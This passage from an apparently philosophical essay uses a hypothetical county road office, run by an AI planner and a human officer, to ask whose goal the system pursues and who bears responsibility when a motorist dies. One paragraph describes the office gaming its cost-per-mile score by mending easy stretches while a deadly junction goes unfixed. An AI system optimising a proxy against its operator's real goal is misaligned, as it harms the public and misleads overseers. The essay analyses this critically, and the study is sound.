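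In economic terms, the county is a principal that delegates to two agents. It can't reprogram the officer, so it relies on pay, targets and a limit on how long she spends on each plan. It can shape the planner more directly through the score. Korinek and Balwit see a deep similarity between the two tasks, because programmers also have to work around systems they can't fully change, and managers sometimes change what their staff want. If the county has led both the officer and the planner to favour cheap jobs, low spending is the county's goal, even when nobody at the county looks at the bookings.

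Unlike the others, this reading explains why the planner and the officer might lean the same way. It also fits the criteria of origin and revision. Its weakness is that what the county measures may differ from what it wants. Suppose the county adopted cost per mile as a rough guide to value for money, and the office lowers it by mending long, easy stretches that push up the total bill. The county would object if it noticed. The office is then pursuing the county's measure without serving its goal, and no person involved wants the result. If that pattern also persisted through new staff, a new model and attempts to correct the score, the case for calling it the office's own goal would be much stronger than for a preference the county could remove next week.

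### Does owning a goal require interests?

Some people would object that an office can't have goals of its own because nothing matters to it. An animal that fails to find food dies, so finding food is good for it. If spending rises, taxpayers lose money and the officer may lose her job, but the office itself suffers nothing. Miehling and colleagues come close to this idea when they mention "normativity", which they describe as generating one's own goals. The term comes from work by Barandiaran and colleagues.

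Defenders of functional accounts reply that any state that functions as a goal is a goal. Köhler illustrates the approach with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. A state counts as this belief if seeing the beer normally produces it and if, together with the goal of having a beer, it leads a person to go to the fridge. What the state is made of doesn't matter. Köhler thinks that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, likewise has the goal of winning, because it represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves that tend to win. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also characterise AI agents without requiring them to have humanlike mental states.

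List separates having goals from mattering morally. He suggests that only something with at least the potential for subjective experience can matter for its own sake, and he thinks firms and present-day AI systems lack that potential. A university can still own buildings and sign contracts, because giving it those rights serves people. On this view, the road office could have a goal even though nobody could wrong it by frustrating that goal.

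The functional reply shows that a system without interests can have a goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is the system's own. AlphaGo Zero's developers chose winning at Go as its goal, and they could have trained it for another game. Even a simple robot has a functional goal if it looks for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket, an example Nyholm cites from Pettit.

So owning a goal takes more than function, but having interests is a poor candidate for the missing requirement. The hired driver has plenty of interests, and the airport is still his passenger's destination. Requiring interests would also exclude a firm that keeps seeking profit even as its entire staff is replaced, which is among the clearest examples of a goal that belongs to a whole. Someone could reserve the word "own" for living things and still make the same predictions about where the crew goes.

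### Who is responsible for the junction

Suppose a motorist dies at the bad junction in a week when the crew was on Mill Lane, and an auditor finds that low spending had become the office's own goal. The county might be tempted to say that the system made the decision. List warns against exactly this excuse. Treating a corporation as a legal person doesn't absolve its directors, and he thinks that the same should hold for AI systems. People remain responsible according to the parts they played, and he distinguishes three kinds:

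- Enacting. The officer approved the job. She is responsible to the extent that she acted knowingly, willingly and without coercion. If she had forty plans to review before lunch and the summary left out the junction, she may bear little blame for this booking, but perhaps some for not telling anyone that she couldn't do the job properly.
- Authorising. County managers allowed the office to operate and could have suspended it.
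- Designing. Somebody chose cost per mile as the score and decided what the officer would see at the gate.

A machine's unpredictability does little to excuse the people who design or use it. Nyholm points out that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine that behaves at random can be responsible for the harm it does. Köhler draws on the rules for working animals such as police dogs. Trainers have to train the dogs well, limit the risks and warn users, while handlers have to protect bystanders. He would hold designers of AI systems to stricter rules than dog trainers, because designers have much more control over what they make.

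If the system as a whole has a goal of its own, it might be another party to hold responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but List thinks the legal responsibility anyone bore was too small for the harm. Holding the company itself responsible, for instance through its assets or its permission to operate, could have filled the gap. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) uses the same reasoning to support civil and even criminal liability for corporations.

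Having a goal isn't enough to make something a suitable target of blame. We don't blame foxes for killing hens, for example. List also requires that the target can judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. A road office with a compliant officer would probably fail this test. Residents can write in to say that people are dying at the junction, and the planner may draft a thoughtful reply, but the crew still goes to Mill Lane. An officer who takes their letters seriously and can rewrite the task gives the office some ability to respond to moral reasons. So if the county reduces her role to pressing "accept", it becomes harder to blame the office instead of the county.

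For high-stakes uses, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems only if they can bear responsibility or their legal representatives take it on in full. Where neither developers nor regulators can make a system responsible, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding for present technology and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. Nyholm expects fewer gaps in responsibility, because people can usually stop or update the machines they use.

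Responsibility is also a poor guide to whose goal the office was pursuing. The county may have to compensate the motorist's family even if everyone in the office wanted the junction fixed and had neglected to check the bookings. An office can also do exactly what its operator wants and still harm outsiders, which Korinek and Balwit treat as a separate problem of "social alignment".

An inquiry into the death would do better to start with questions like those Nyholm suggests: who could have stopped the system, whose preferences it was following, who was best placed to see what it was doing, and who understood how it worked. At the road office, the answers could be, in that order, the officer, the county, the repair crews and the planner's developer, and each would be responsible for something different.
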